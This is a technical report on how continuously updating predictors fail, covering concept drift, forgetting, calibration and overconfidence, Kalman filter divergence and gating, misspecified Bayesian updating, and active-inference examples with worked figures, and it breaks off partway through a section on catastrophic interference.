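# How continuously updating predictive AI fails: drift, forgetting, overconfidence and confident misinterpretation

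## What it means for a predictor to keep updating, and the four ways it can fail

A continuously updating system is a predictor whose estimates, parameters or stored notes keep changing while it is in use. Examples include navigation software that corrects its estimate of a ship's position with every new reading, and a video app that retrains its recommender on the day's clicks. The alternative is a fixed model, which its developers train once, test, release and then leave unchanged until the next version. Updating is attractive because a fixed model's predictions get worse as shoppers change their habits, machines wear and facts go out of date.

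Updates can also make a predictor worse in four main ways. Its behaviour can drift as the effects of updates accumulate. It can lose earlier knowledge as it learns from new material, which researchers call forgetting. It can be overconfident, with predictions more certain than its track record supports. And it can become so committed to a wrong interpretation of the data that contrary data no longer corrects it, which this report calls confident misinterpretation.

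### What changes, and what drives the change

The simplest thing to update is a state estimate, a few numbers that describe the current situation, such as a ship's position or the daily demand for a product. New measurements change these numbers, but the rule for updating them stays the same. In a neural network, updates change the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Different inputs share the same weights, so an update meant for one kind of input can alter the output for another. Language models can also have a text memory, made up of notes that software saves and gives back to the model with later requests. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) similarly sorts updating methods for language models into changes to context, parameters, and external memory or state.

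Where a change is stored affects how easily an operator can undo it. An operator can delete a bad document or note, but nobody has a reliable way to remove one harmful pattern from a network's weights, as *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) points out.

Each update also needs a signal to determine its direction. The best signal is the true outcome, but it can be slow to arrive. A sales forecaster gets it within a day, while a model that predicts loan defaults may wait years. User reactions arrive faster and in bulk, but they record what people click or accept, which may differ from what is correct. The easiest signal to obtain is the system's own prediction, which some training methods treat as the right answer (a pseudo-label). Test-time adaptation, in which a trained model adjusts itself to the unlabelled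 inputs it meets in use, often relies on signals of this kind, in which case nothing outside the model checks the update.

### Which systems update, and which stay fixed

Recommendation and advertising systems are the clearest case of continuous updating in late 2026. *Rec-Distill* (2026) describes the general industrial pattern as batch training on stored data followed by streaming training on new user interactions. *TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, where it selects live-stream advertisements for a service with more than 400 million daily users. The system trains continually on incoming feedback, periodically copies the new parameters to the machines that serve requests, and recomputes the identifiers of active advertisements every minute. It trains on whether users entered a live room after seeing an advertisement, which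 is a real reaction, but also on an expected-revenue label that is a score from another model later in the same pipeline.

Faster updates leave less time for checking. Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) reports that the delay in updating its recommendation models fell from 3–6 hours in 2021–2022 to about one minute. On the most careful of Meta's three routes, engineers validate an update for tens of minutes, then try it on 10% of the serving machines for another 15 minutes. On the fastest, they run only basic sanity checks and rely on detecting failures quickly and rolling back. A few coding tools also retrain on live use. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours for a code-completion model, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports about five hours for a coding agent.

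Most chatbots, by contrast, have weights that stay fixed between releases. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, they can seem to learn from earlier chats because the model can consult a separate database. One reason for keeping the weights fixed is to preserve certification. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that a released model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews and external sign-offs, all of which refer to one exact set of weights, so any change to the weights forfeits the certification.

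The memory around the fixed weights does change. Meta's Muse Wonder models can retain information across conversations (Mobile Computing Today, *Meta Launches Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Memory Company's *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a method that turns success verdicts and user corrections into written rules, which a frozen model retrieves on later tasks. Some language models can rewrite their own weights, but only in the laboratory. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights whose best self-edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves.

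### Drift in the world and drift in the system

A supermarket chain, for example, might forecast how many tins of soup each shop will sell tomorrow. The forecaster uses the temperature, the day of the week and whether soup is on offer, and it updates every night from the day's sales.

The conditions this forecaster faces can change in several ways. In an input shift, the mix of inputs changes, but their link to the outcome does not. For example, a mild winter brings more warm days than usual, but the shop still sells as much soup on a cold Tuesday as before. In a label shift, the frequency of each outcome changes, as when days of heavy soup sales become more common overall. In a relation shift, the link between the inputs and the outcome changes. For example, after a rival across the road closes, the shop sells twice as many tins on the same kind of cold Tuesday.

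Terminology varies, and *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) includes a table that matches up the competing names. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) counts any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes as concept drift, and calls input shift "virtual" and relation shift "real". This report uses the term only for relation shift, a narrower usage that *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) also records. The distinction matters in practice because input shift can be detected from the inputs alone, while detecting relation shift typically requires labelled outcomes.

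Concept drift can also be sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring. It is sudden when the rival closes on a Monday. In gradual drift, old and new patterns alternate for a while, with the new one becoming steadily more frequent. In incremental drift, the pattern moves through intermediate stages with no clear boundary. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of payment fraud, where fraudsters moved over time from stolen cards to virtual cards and bots. Recurring drift brings back an old pattern, such as higher soup sales in winter. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) excludes one-off outliers and noise, so a single unusual day doesn't count as drift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* calls the connection between concept drift and a model's loss, the measure of its error, "rather vague" and dependent on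 the type of model and the setting.

Model drift is a gradual change in the system's own behaviour that its updates cause, whether or not the world has changed. Suppose each shop orders exactly as many tins as the forecaster predicts, and the forecaster learns from recorded sales. A shop can't sell tins it doesn't have, so recorded sales never exceed the forecast, and every nightly correction is zero or downward. Customers want as much soup as ever, but the forecast and the orders fall together, and the sales record appears to confirm each reduction. A chain would avoid this by ordering more than the forecast or by recording unmet demand, but nothing in the nightly update rule prevents it.

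### Forgetting, overconfidence and confident misinterpretation

Forgetting is loss of performance on earlier material because of later learning. After a summer of nightly updates, the soup forecaster may predict July well but have lost most of what it learned about the first cold week of autumn. Researchers often measure this by backward transfer. For each earlier task, they take the accuracy after the final stage of training and subtract the accuracy just after the system learned that task, then average the differences. A negative average means forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* applied the measure both to methods that change the model's weights and to methods that don't. Forgetting can occur even when the weights stay fixed. One method, which only rewrites the model's instructions, gained almost 40% on financial questions and then lost nearly all of that gain after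 moving to biology.

*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examines models at Bosch that had to learn 25 product configurations over five years while the older configurations stayed in production. The volume of sensor data often makes it infeasible to keep it all and retrain from scratch. Methods designed to limit forgetting lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to alternatives such as plain fine-tuning.

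Overconfidence concerns what the system reports about its own reliability. Accuracy is how often a predictor is right, and calibration is how well its stated confidence agrees with that frequency. Say the forecaster also makes a yes-or-no call each evening on whether the soup will sell out, with a confidence attached, and that an analyst groups 1,000 invented calls by confidence:

| Stated confidence | Calls | Calls that were right | Frequency right | Gap |
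|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 116 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 213 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Accuracy is 729 out of 1,000, or about 73%. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by each row's share of the calls: 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.091. The bottom row, where the forecaster states 95% and is right 80% of the time, contributes 0.075 of that. A second forecaster that made the same calls but gave every one a confidence of 73% would be equally accurate and have a calibration error close to zero. But it would be less useful, because the shop could no longer tell the safer calls from the doubtful ones.

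A low calibration error can mislead in other ways. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the number of groups, and that a predictor can score well by stating high confidence for everything when accuracy is high. Opposite errors within a group can also cancel, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. In the top row of the table, the 116 correct calls might be 70 out of 100 in city shops and 46 out of 100 in village shops, and the row would look just as good. This happened with a real model in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), where the pooled figures were close to perfect calibration but one category of decisions was overconfident by 0.22. *V-ECE* (2026) traces the current interest in calibration to a 2017 finding that deep networks are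 systematically overconfident, a problem that later designs have only partly corrected.

Confident misinterpretation is overconfidence combined with a misreading of the evidence that should correct it. Suppose the rival shop closes in the same week that soup goes on offer. Sales jump, and the forecaster assigns 99% probability to the offer as the cause. The offer then ends and sales stay high. If each week of high sales is ten times as likely under the rival explanation, correct updating lowers the 99% to about 91% after one week and about 50% after two. A forecaster that misinterprets the evidence never makes this correction. It may drop the high sales as outliers, or count them as a lasting effect of the offer, in which case evidence against its explanation strengthens it. An analyst who tallies hits and misses can find plain overconfidence, but may miss this failure if the tally leaves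 out the discarded days.

### How fast to update

Much of the difficulty is already present in the simplest updating rule, the exponentially weighted running average:

m ← m + α(x − m)

Here m is the current estimate, x is the new observation, and α is a rate between 0 and 1. Engineers call the difference x − m the innovation. Repeating the rule gives the newest observation a weight of α, the one before it α(1 − α), and the one before that α(1 − α)², so an observation's weight shrinks geometrically as it ages.

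If the observations carry independent noise with variance σ², the variance of the estimate is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which comes to ασ²/(2 − α). Lucas and Saccucci give this result in their work on industrial control charts. A small α therefore produces a steady estimate. But the average age of the data behind the estimate is (1 − α)/α steps, a figure that Movellan, in *A Quickie on Exponential Smoothing*, derives along with the size of the plain average that would be equally noisy, (2 − α)/α observations. When the true value rises by d per step, the estimate trails it by d(1 − α)/α. With σ = 1 and d = 0.05:

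| Rate α | Equivalent number of observations | Noise (standard deviation) | Lag behind the trend | Weight of an observation 50 steps old, relative to the newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 199 | 0.07 | 4.95 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 19 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.05 | practically zero |

The slow rate gives a smooth but badly outdated estimate, while the fast one follows the trend closely but jumps with each day's noise. The combined error (the square root of the sum of the two squared errors) is smallest, at about 0.39, when the rate is near 0.19. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) shows that tuning the learning rate cannot make the sum of noise and drift errors arbitrarily small for a much broader class of learning algorithms either. In the example, the best rate rises to about 0.28 if the trend doubles and falls to about 0.125 if the noise doubles instead.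 *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) finds the same pattern in its own setting, where the tuned step size grows with the movement of the target and shrinks with the noise. A rate set in a quiet year will therefore be wrong when market conditions change.

The last column shows forgetting. With daily updates at α = 0.1, last winter's soup sales have no measurable influence by the time winter returns. At α = 0.01, they still carry about 2.6% of the newest day's weight, but the estimate lags the trend by almost five times the daily noise. So no single rate avoids both lag and forgetting. Slow updating has a counterpart in language models, which *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* calls "catastrophic memorizing," the failure to rewrite a belief after the fact behind it has changed.

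Rather than rely on a fixed learning rate alone, designers can store old examples and mix them into new training (replay), speed up learning when a drift detector raises an alarm, or use a Kalman filter, which recomputes the rate at every step from its estimate of its own uncertainty. Replay depends on representative examples, drift detection depends on reliable alarms, and the Kalman filter depends on an accurate uncertainty estimate.

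Evidence about the four failures comes in several kinds, each with different uses. Mathematical proofs can show that a failure must follow from stated assumptions, but not that a real system meets them. Controlled experiments isolate a cause by changing one thing at a time, usually in small models and over short periods. Simulated deployments run for weeks or up to a year, which lets small errors accumulate, but in an environment the experimenters designed. Studies of predictors in use measure how large the effects are in practice, though it is hard to separate changes in the system from changes in its surroundings. Incident reports establish that a failure has happened at least once but give little indication of how often. Tests of detectors measure how many failures a detector catches, how late it catches them, and how many false alarms it raises.

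## Mathematical results: how an estimator becomes certain of a wrong state

The Kalman filter, which sets its own updating rate, is the standard method for tracking ships, aircraft and spacecraft. When its assumptions hold, it gives the best available compromise between noise and lag. When the uncertainty it calculates for its own estimate is too small, the updating rate drops close to zero and the estimate barely responds to new data, including data that would reveal the error.

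### How the filter works

To track a single quantity, such as a ship's position along a channel, the filter stores an estimate, m, and the variance it calculates for the error in m, P. This section calls P the claimed variance because it comes from the designer's assumptions, not from comparing m with the true value.

The designer supplies R, the variance of the sensor noise, and Q, the process noise, which is the variance that the true value could gain between readings. If the model otherwise treats the true value as constant, each reading z goes through four steps:

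1. Prediction: m stays the same, and the claimed variance grows to P⁻ = P + Q.
2. Innovation: the filter computes z − m, which should have variance S = P⁻ + R.
3. Gain: K = P⁻/S.
4. Update: m ← m + K(z − m), and P ← (1 − K)P⁻.

The gain K plays the same role as the rate α in the previous section's running average. It is close to 1 when the estimate is much less certain than the sensor reading, and close to 0 when it is much more certain. *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters* (Cantone and Chirkis, 2019), a US Navy report for safety engineers, describes Q as a measure of the designer's confidence in the model, with smaller values meaning greater confidence.

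The reading z appears in the update of m but not in the update of P. With Q = 0, the last step simplifies to 1/P(new) = 1/P + 1/R, so every reading adds the same amount of certainty whatever its value. If R = 1 and the filter starts with almost no information, the computed variance P is about 1/n after n readings. Ten readings near 0 give the same P as ten readings that alternate between −50 and 50.

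*Weak in the NEES?* (Chen, Heckman and colleagues, 2018) explains that an estimator's equations guarantee that its calculated errors match its actual errors when the designer knows the full structure of the system. The guarantee no longer holds when the true value does something that the model excludes.

### A jump that the model excludes

Suppose a filter with R = 1 and Q = 0 has taken 100 readings near 0. Its estimate is about 0 and its computed standard deviation is 0.1. The true value then jumps to 5 and stays there. The gain for the next reading is 1/101, so the estimate moves only to about 0.05. After ten readings near 5, the estimate is the plain average of all 110 readings, 50/110 ≈ 0.45, with a computed standard deviation of 1/√110 ≈ 0.095. The error is about 4.55, or about 48 computed standard deviations.

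More data corrects the estimate slowly. The estimate comes within 0.5 of the truth only after 900 readings at the new level. Because the claimed error also shrinks, it takes about 62,400 readings for the actual error to fall within two claimed standard deviations.

Now give the same filter process noise of Q = 0.01. Its claimed variance no longer shrinks toward zero. It settles where the certainty gained from each reading balances the uncertainty added between readings, at a claimed standard deviation of 0.31 and a gain of 0.095. From then on the filter is a running average with that rate, and each reading removes 9.5% of the remaining error. Ignoring the random noise in individual readings, the two versions recover as follows:

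| Readings since the jump | Error with Q = 0 | In claimed standard deviations | Error with Q = 0.01 | In claimed standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.95 | 50 | 4.52 | 15 |
| 10 | 4.55 | 48 | 1.84 | 6 |
| 50 | 3.33 | 41 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 35 | under 0.01 | practically zero |

The filter with process noise is also badly overconfident at first, but only for about 20 readings. However, process noise makes its estimate noisier in quiet periods. If the true value never moves, its typical error is about 0.22, while the error of the filter without process noise is 0.10 after 100 readings and still falling.

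Process noise only partly compensates for a wrong model. If the true value rises by 0.1 per step instead of jumping once, the filter with Q = 0.01 stays 0.95 behind it indefinitely, which is three times the standard deviation it calculates for its error. Cantone and Chirkis tested a similar case, in which the filter's model treated a vehicle as stationary although it was moving at about a tenth of a foot per second. With Q at 0.001, the estimate was smooth but drifted away from the truth. They raised Q in steps to 1, where the estimate matched the noisy readings almost exactly and the filter served no purpose. Including the vehicle's speed in the model would have removed the cause of the lag.

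### Filter divergence in spacecraft navigation

Filter divergence occurs when a filter's actual error grows, or fails to shrink, while the filter continues to run normally. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (Walsh, 2024) links it particularly to filters that come to underestimate their own error. The problem is almost as old as the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960.

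In early space navigation, filters often became overconfident because they treated a curved relation between position and measurement as a straight line. *On Underweighting Nonlinear Measurements*, by Zanetti, DeMars and Bishop, traces the history to 1966, when Denham and Pines showed that this approximation can be inadequate if the effect of the curvature is about as large as the sensor's error. For example, if a laser measures the distance to another spacecraft 1 km away with an error of 0.1 m, and the estimated position is wrong by 20 m sideways, the true distance differs from the expected one by about 0.2 m, twice the sensor error. The straight-line approximation predicts no difference. The filter therefore treats the reading as more precise than it is and reduces its computed variance too much.

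William Lear and others encountered this problem in the early 1970s while preparing navigation software for the Space Shuttle. When position errors were large and sensors were very precise, the filter's computed variance fell faster than the actual error. New readings then had little effect, even when far from the prediction. Denham and Pines had proposed adding a constant amount to the assumed sensor noise. Lear's remedy, called underweighting, ties the addition to the filter's current uncertainty. In one dimension, it replaces S = P⁻ + R with S = 1.2P⁻ + R whenever the computed position error exceeds 1,000 metres. Normally, a near-perfect reading would cut the computed variance down to R. The extra term preserves at least a sixth of the earlier variance, so later readings still have some weight.

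Lear and colleagues settled on the method by trial and error. Zanetti and colleagues, who report that only internal NASA memos document the original work, derive the extra term from a bound on the curvature, which gives designers a starting value to tune.

Underweighting stops the claimed variance from collapsing at the start, when it is still large. It would not help the filter in the jump example, where P is already 0.01 and an extra 20% of that is negligible. Process noise permanently maintains some uncertainty, so it also helps with later changes.

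### Testing for surprise

Although a filter's claimed variance ignores how surprising the readings are, its innovations do not. The normalized innovation squared, or NIS, divides the squared innovation by the variance that the filter expects for it:

NIS = (z − m)²/S

If the model is right, this figure averages 1 for a single sensor and stays below 3.84 on 95% of readings. The limit comes from the chi-square distribution, which describes squared Gaussian noise. In the jump example, the first reading at the new level gives 25/1.01, or about 25, so the test catches the failure immediately.

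A related test, the normalized estimation error squared, compares the filter's actual error with its computed variance. It requires the true state, so engineers usually run it in simulation, while NIS also works on live sensor data. Chen and colleagues average both figures over many simulated runs. The filter is overconfident if an average is above the upper limit and underconfident if it is below the lower limit.

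On the tenth reading after the jump, NIS is about 21, while the normalized estimation error is about 2,270. NIS divides by a variance that is mostly sensor noise, so it can stay low even when the error is large compared with the claimed error, provided the error is small compared with that noise. If the true value had jumped to 1 instead of 5, a typical reading would give an ordinary NIS of about 1, even though the estimate would be wrong by ten claimed standard deviations. Averaging makes such an error easier to detect. Over the 20 readings after the smaller jump, mean NIS would be about 1.8, above the one-sided 95% limit of 1.57 for an average of that length.

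### When the test throws away the evidence

Many systems use NIS as a gate as well as an alarm, discarding any reading whose NIS exceeds the limit and skipping the update. This protects the estimate from a broken sensor or a stray reflection, but it relies on large disagreements coming from bad readings rather than a bad estimate.

A gate at 3.84 makes the jump example much worse. With Q = 0, the filter accepts a reading only if it lies within about 2 of the old estimate. When the true value is 5, sensor noise produces such a reading only about once in 800 readings. The accepted readings average about 1.7, and the first one moves the estimate by less than 0.02. Without the gate, the estimate would have reached 4.4 after 800 readings.

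Anyone who audits only the accepted readings will find nothing wrong, because each has a NIS below 3.84. This form of confident misinterpretation comes from combining two reasonable parts, a variance that shrinks with experience and a rule for ignoring outliers.

The gate eventually widens enough to accept readings again, because process noise adds 0.01 to the filter's computed variance with each skipped update. If every reading were exactly 5, the gate would accept one only after about 540 rejections. With realistic noise, it typically accepts an unusually low reading after about a hundred. Without a gate, the same filter needed about 20 readings to bring its error within two computed standard deviations.

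A small experiment by Cantone and Chirkis shows that a gate can do harm even without a sudden change in the true state. A stationary vehicle was at 1.0 foot, and the filter discarded readings more than one standard deviation from its prediction. Of ten valid readings, it accepted only 0.60, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.40, which average 0.45, and it rejected a reading of exactly 1.00. The first two readings were low by chance, and the gate then accepted only other low readings. Cantone and Chirkis note that one standard deviation is a far stricter limit than engineers would normally choose, but the mechanism is the same at any limit. They describe a filter that rejects everything as behaving "as though it has become smart". They also describe a satellite filter whose model leaves out changes in atmospheric drag. Its prediction errors build up until the gate rejects the measurements, after which nothing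 corrects the estimated orbit.

Gating also distorts the statistics that engineers use to tune a filter. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) calculates the size of this effect when the model is exactly right. With a 95% gate, accepted two-dimensional measurements have an average NIS of 1.685 instead of the textbook 2 (in one dimension, about 0.76 instead of 1). An automatic tuning rule that adjusts R to bring the average up to 2 will set R below the sensor's true noise, which narrows the gate and leads to more rejections.

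In 1,200 simulated tracking runs, the ordinary tuning rule's final noise estimate was 0.797 times the true value. The filter using that rule accepted 91.0% of readings, compared with 93.6% for a gated filter with fixed settings. With a rule that corrected for the gate, the final estimate was 1.042 times the true value and the filter accepted 93.9% of readings. The correction also reduced the average position error from 4.9 to 4.1, but the uncertainty ranges of those two figures overlap, so the benefit for tracking is much less well established than the bias in the noise estimate.

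A filter can also give surprising readings less weight instead of discarding them. Walsh built a filter that allows for occasional very large sensor errors and raises its noise estimate for a reading in proportion to how surprising that reading is. In 1,000 simulated runs with such errors, three other filters designed to handle outliers lost track of the target 28, 36 and 41 times, while Walsh's never lost it. Walsh's filter had an advantage, however, because the simulated noise matched its noise model. Under a different outlier pattern, two of the four filters lost no tracks, one lost two and one lost three, and an older method was more accurate than Walsh's. The simulations tested only scattered bad readings, so they don't show how quickly such a filter would recover from a lasting jump in the true value.

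### Bayesian updating when every hypothesis is wrong

The Kalman filter is a special case of Bayesian updating, in which each observation multiplies the probability of a hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicted the observation. In the jump example, the filter's hypotheses cover many possible values for the state, but under all of them the state never changes. The filter's claimed variance therefore measures only uncertainty about which constant value is right and doesn't account for the possibility that the state changes.

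For example, suppose a coin lands heads 45% of the time, but the only two hypotheses available are 20% and 60%, each with a starting probability of one half. Each head multiplies the odds for 60% by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = 1/2. After 100 tosses with 45 heads, the odds are 3⁴⁵ × (1/2)⁵⁵, or about 82,000 to 1 in favour of 60%, so a correct calculation has produced near-certainty about a false hypothesis.

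The odds vary a lot from run to run, because turning one tail into a head multiplies them by six. With 40 heads, the odds would be only about 10 to 1, and in roughly one run in ten the 20% hypothesis would be ahead. By 1,000 tosses, the 60% hypothesis is ahead almost every time.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts data from another, determines which hypothesis wins. If the true probability of an outcome x is p(x) and a hypothesis gives it q(x), the divergence is the sum over all outcomes of p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]. For the coin, it is 0.159 for the 20% hypothesis and 0.046 for the 60% hypothesis. The logarithm of the odds in favor of the 60% hypothesis therefore grows by an average of 0.113 per toss, which gives odds of 82,000 to 1 after 100 tosses.

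Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966. *Overconfidence and Prejudice* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2019), which builds on the result, states that as data accumulates, beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. That divergence can still be large. Bayesian updating compares hypotheses only with one another, so it can't reveal that all of them are poor, but checking a hypothesis directly against the data can. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, 45 or fewer heads in 100 tosses would happen less than once in 500 attempts. NIS is the same kind of check for the filter.

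The result holds only if the observations keep coming from the same process and the closest hypothesis starts with a probability above zero. If two hypotheses are equally close, the odds between them wander without settling. When there are infinitely many hypotheses, further technical conditions apply. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) point out in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that these are considerably stricter than the conditions needed when the true hypothesis is available. The theorem is about exact Bayesian calculation. A language model that keeps to a wrong reading of a conversation may be doing something quite different, so that behaviour needs its own experiments.

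Heidhues and colleagues apply the theorem to a person who is certain that their ability is 1 unit higher than it is, but who otherwise learns correctly. The person's success depends on ability, on how society treats their group, and on chance. They also receive direct but noisy signals about how their group is treated. Because their success keeps falling short of what they expect, they come to believe that their group is treated worse than it is. In a version with one group, if the noise in success has variance v and the noise in the direct signals has variance w, the long-run error about treatment is −w/(v + w). When both variances are 1, the error is −0.5. If v falls to 0.25, the error grows to −0.8, because the person can attribute less of the shortfall to chance. If w falls to 0.25 instead, the error shrinks to −0.2, because the direct signals are more accurate.

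### Weaker updates or a better model

One common response is to make each observation count for less. Tempered updating raises the probability of each observation to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. Setting η = 1 gives ordinary updating, and at η = 0 the observations have no effect.

Grünwald and van Ommen found a case where tempering makes a large difference. They generated data in which the average value of y was always 0. About half of the points had random noise, and the other half sat exactly at the origin with no noise. The model wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, but it included the correct flat line among a family of increasingly complicated curves. Ordinary Bayesian updating should have settled on the flat line, the closest hypothesis available, but as the sample grew, it moved toward ever more complicated curves and predicted poorly.

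This happens because an average of many complicated curves can imitate noise that varies from place to place, which no single curve in the family can do. The average gets a better probability score than the flat line, so updating favours its components, even though they predict the value of y badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at the origin, ordinary updating worked well. Their method for choosing η from the data also predicted well, and in one example with 100 points it chose about 0.4. Ordinary Bayesian methods for choosing η did not help, because they tend to select a value near 1.

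The evidence comes from simulations, and Grünwald and van Ommen say that whether the same thing happens with real data needs further study. The simulations do show that the Bayesian result can fail in a fairly ordinary regression problem, and that tempering did little harm when the model was correct.

Tempering is less useful when even the best available hypothesis is wrong. With η = 0.1, the odds in the coin example are only about 3 to 1 after 100 tosses, but they are back at 82,000 to 1 after 1,000. For a Kalman filter, tempering is equivalent to dividing the sensor variance R by η. In the jump example with Q = 0, tempering with η = 0.1 makes the filter less overconfident, raising its reported standard deviation after ten readings at the new level from 0.095 to 0.30, but the estimate is still 0.45.

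A richer model deals with the cause. If the coin's rate can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely at the start, 45 heads in 100 tosses give an estimate of 45% with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Adding process noise also makes a model richer, because it allows for the state to change. But the designer has to think of the missing possibility in advance, or notice from the innovations that something is missing.

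### Precision, goals and data that an agent selects for itself

The same mathematics appears in theories of the brain. According to *Narrative as active inference*, predictive coding holds that the brain predicts its sensory input and processes only the prediction errors, the differences between what it predicted and what arrived. Active inference extends this idea to action. *Active inference and learning* starts from the premise that perception, action and learning all minimise one quantity, variational free energy. When all the uncertainties are Gaussian, free energy is essentially a sum of squared prediction errors, each weighted by its precision.

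Precision is the inverse of variance, and it determines how much an error changes the estimate. The Kalman gain can be written in the same terms:

K = sensor precision/(sensor precision + prior precision)

In the jump example, the sensor has a precision of 1 and the prior estimate has a precision of 100, which gives the gain of 1/101. An estimator that assigns too much precision to its prior will underreact to errors, and one that assigns too much to its sensors will overreact to noise.

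Some robots use active inference as a control method, which adds another source of error. Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control*, analyse a widely used controller that encodes the robot's goal as part of its belief about where it is now. The difference between belief and measurement then drives the motors. At rest, the belief is a weighted average of the measured position and the goal:

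belief = (σ_g × measurement + σ_y × goal)/(σ_g + σ_y)

Here σ_y and σ_g are the variances assigned to the sensor and the goal term. Suppose a robot arm's target is 1.0 m, but an obstacle has stopped it at 0.6 m. If the two variances are equal, the controller estimates the arm's position as 0.8 m, even if the sensor is perfect.

The bias spreads to anything calculated from that estimate. If the controller learns its sensor's noise from the differences between measurement and belief, a perfect sensor appears to have noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Fault-detection software that relies on the same differences can report a working sensor as broken. Baioumy and colleagues removed the bias by moving the goal out of the belief about the current state and into the rule for choosing actions. In tests on a simulated arm and a real one with seven joints, the new design outperformed the standard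 controller. They stress that the fault lies in one controller design and not in active inference as a whole.

An estimator's actions can also mislead it by determining which data it receives. In *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) call this trap a "bad bootstrap". They simulated a simple bacterium that seeks a chemical source. At each step, it could run forward or tumble into a random new direction. It had to learn what each action did while using its current model to choose between them.

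Tschantz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions: pursuing the goal alone, seeking information alone, balancing the two, and acting at random. After 4,000 learning steps, they ran each learned model for 1,000 more steps and checked whether the bacterium moved at least 50 units closer to the source. Every model learned by the other three methods passed, but 36% of the models learned by pure goal-seeking showed no ability to find the source. Extending the learning period to 10,000 steps didn't change this.

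They examined one of the failed models in detail. It had learned early on that running was less likely than tumbling to keep the bacterium pointed toward the chemical. It therefore tumbled constantly and never collected the data that would have corrected it. The Kalman filter in the jump example receives contrary data and gives it too little weight, whereas this agent never receives it. The error doesn't require high confidence either. A goal-seeking agent can be quite unsure about running and still never try it, because its rule for choosing actions gives no credit for reducing uncertainty. (Entropy minimisation, in which a network trains to make its own predictions more certain, creates a related loop without any action in the world.)

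Tschantz and colleagues found that the goal-seeking agents had the least accurate models of the four groups when tested across the full range of possible actions. The same agents had the lowest error in predicting the results of the actions they chose, so the problem would not have been visible in their own records.

A failed model recovered when it continued learning with the balanced method, which gives some value to information. It tumbled for about 900 more steps, until it had so little left to learn from tumbling that running became the more valuable action to try. A few attempts at running then corrected the wrong belief. Random actions also prevented this failure in the tiny world, but in a larger one they produced much less accurate models than deliberate information-seeking.

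## Controlled experiments on forgetting and on losing the ability to learn

An overconfident Kalman filter barely changes its estimate in response to new data. Neural networks more often learn new material easily but forget the old, because different inputs share the same weights.

### How learning one thing damages another

A network learns by gradient descent. The gradient shows how quickly the loss would rise if each weight increased, and a training step moves every weight a short distance the other way. The learning rate, η, sets the length of the step. If g_new is the gradient on the new data and g_old is the gradient on the old data, one small step on the new data changes the old loss by about

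−η (g_old · g_new)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. If the sum is positive, learning the new material also improves performance on the old material, but if it is negative, the gradients conflict and the loss on the old material rises.

Forgetting can occur in a model with just two weights, w₁ and w₂, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights start at (0,0), and the model trains on one case, in which the input (1,1) should give 2. This brings the weights to (1,1). The model then trains only on a second case, in which the input (1,0) should give 0. The output for that case is w₁, so training pushes w₁ down to 0. The other input is 0, so w₂ has no gradient and stays at 1. The weights end at (0,1), which gives the right output for the new case but 1 instead of 2 for the old one.

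Halfway there, at (0.5,1), the old and new gradients conflict. If the loss is half the squared error, the old gradient is (−0.5,−0.5) and the new one is (0.5,0), so their dot product is −0.25. A step on the new loss with η = 0.1 should raise the old loss by about 0.025, and the exact increase is 0.026.

The model could fit both cases perfectly with the weights (0,2). But fitting the new case doesn't require raising w₂, so gradient descent on that case alone stops at the nearest point that fits it. Training on both cases together leads to (0,2).

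### From protecting weights to protecting outputs

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network addition facts involving the number one, then facts involving two. The network lost the first set while learning the second. They called this catastrophic interference.

The best-known remedy of the deep-learning era is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017 and tested on image tasks and Atari games. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

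total loss = new loss + (λ/2) Σ F_k (θ_k − θ*_k)²

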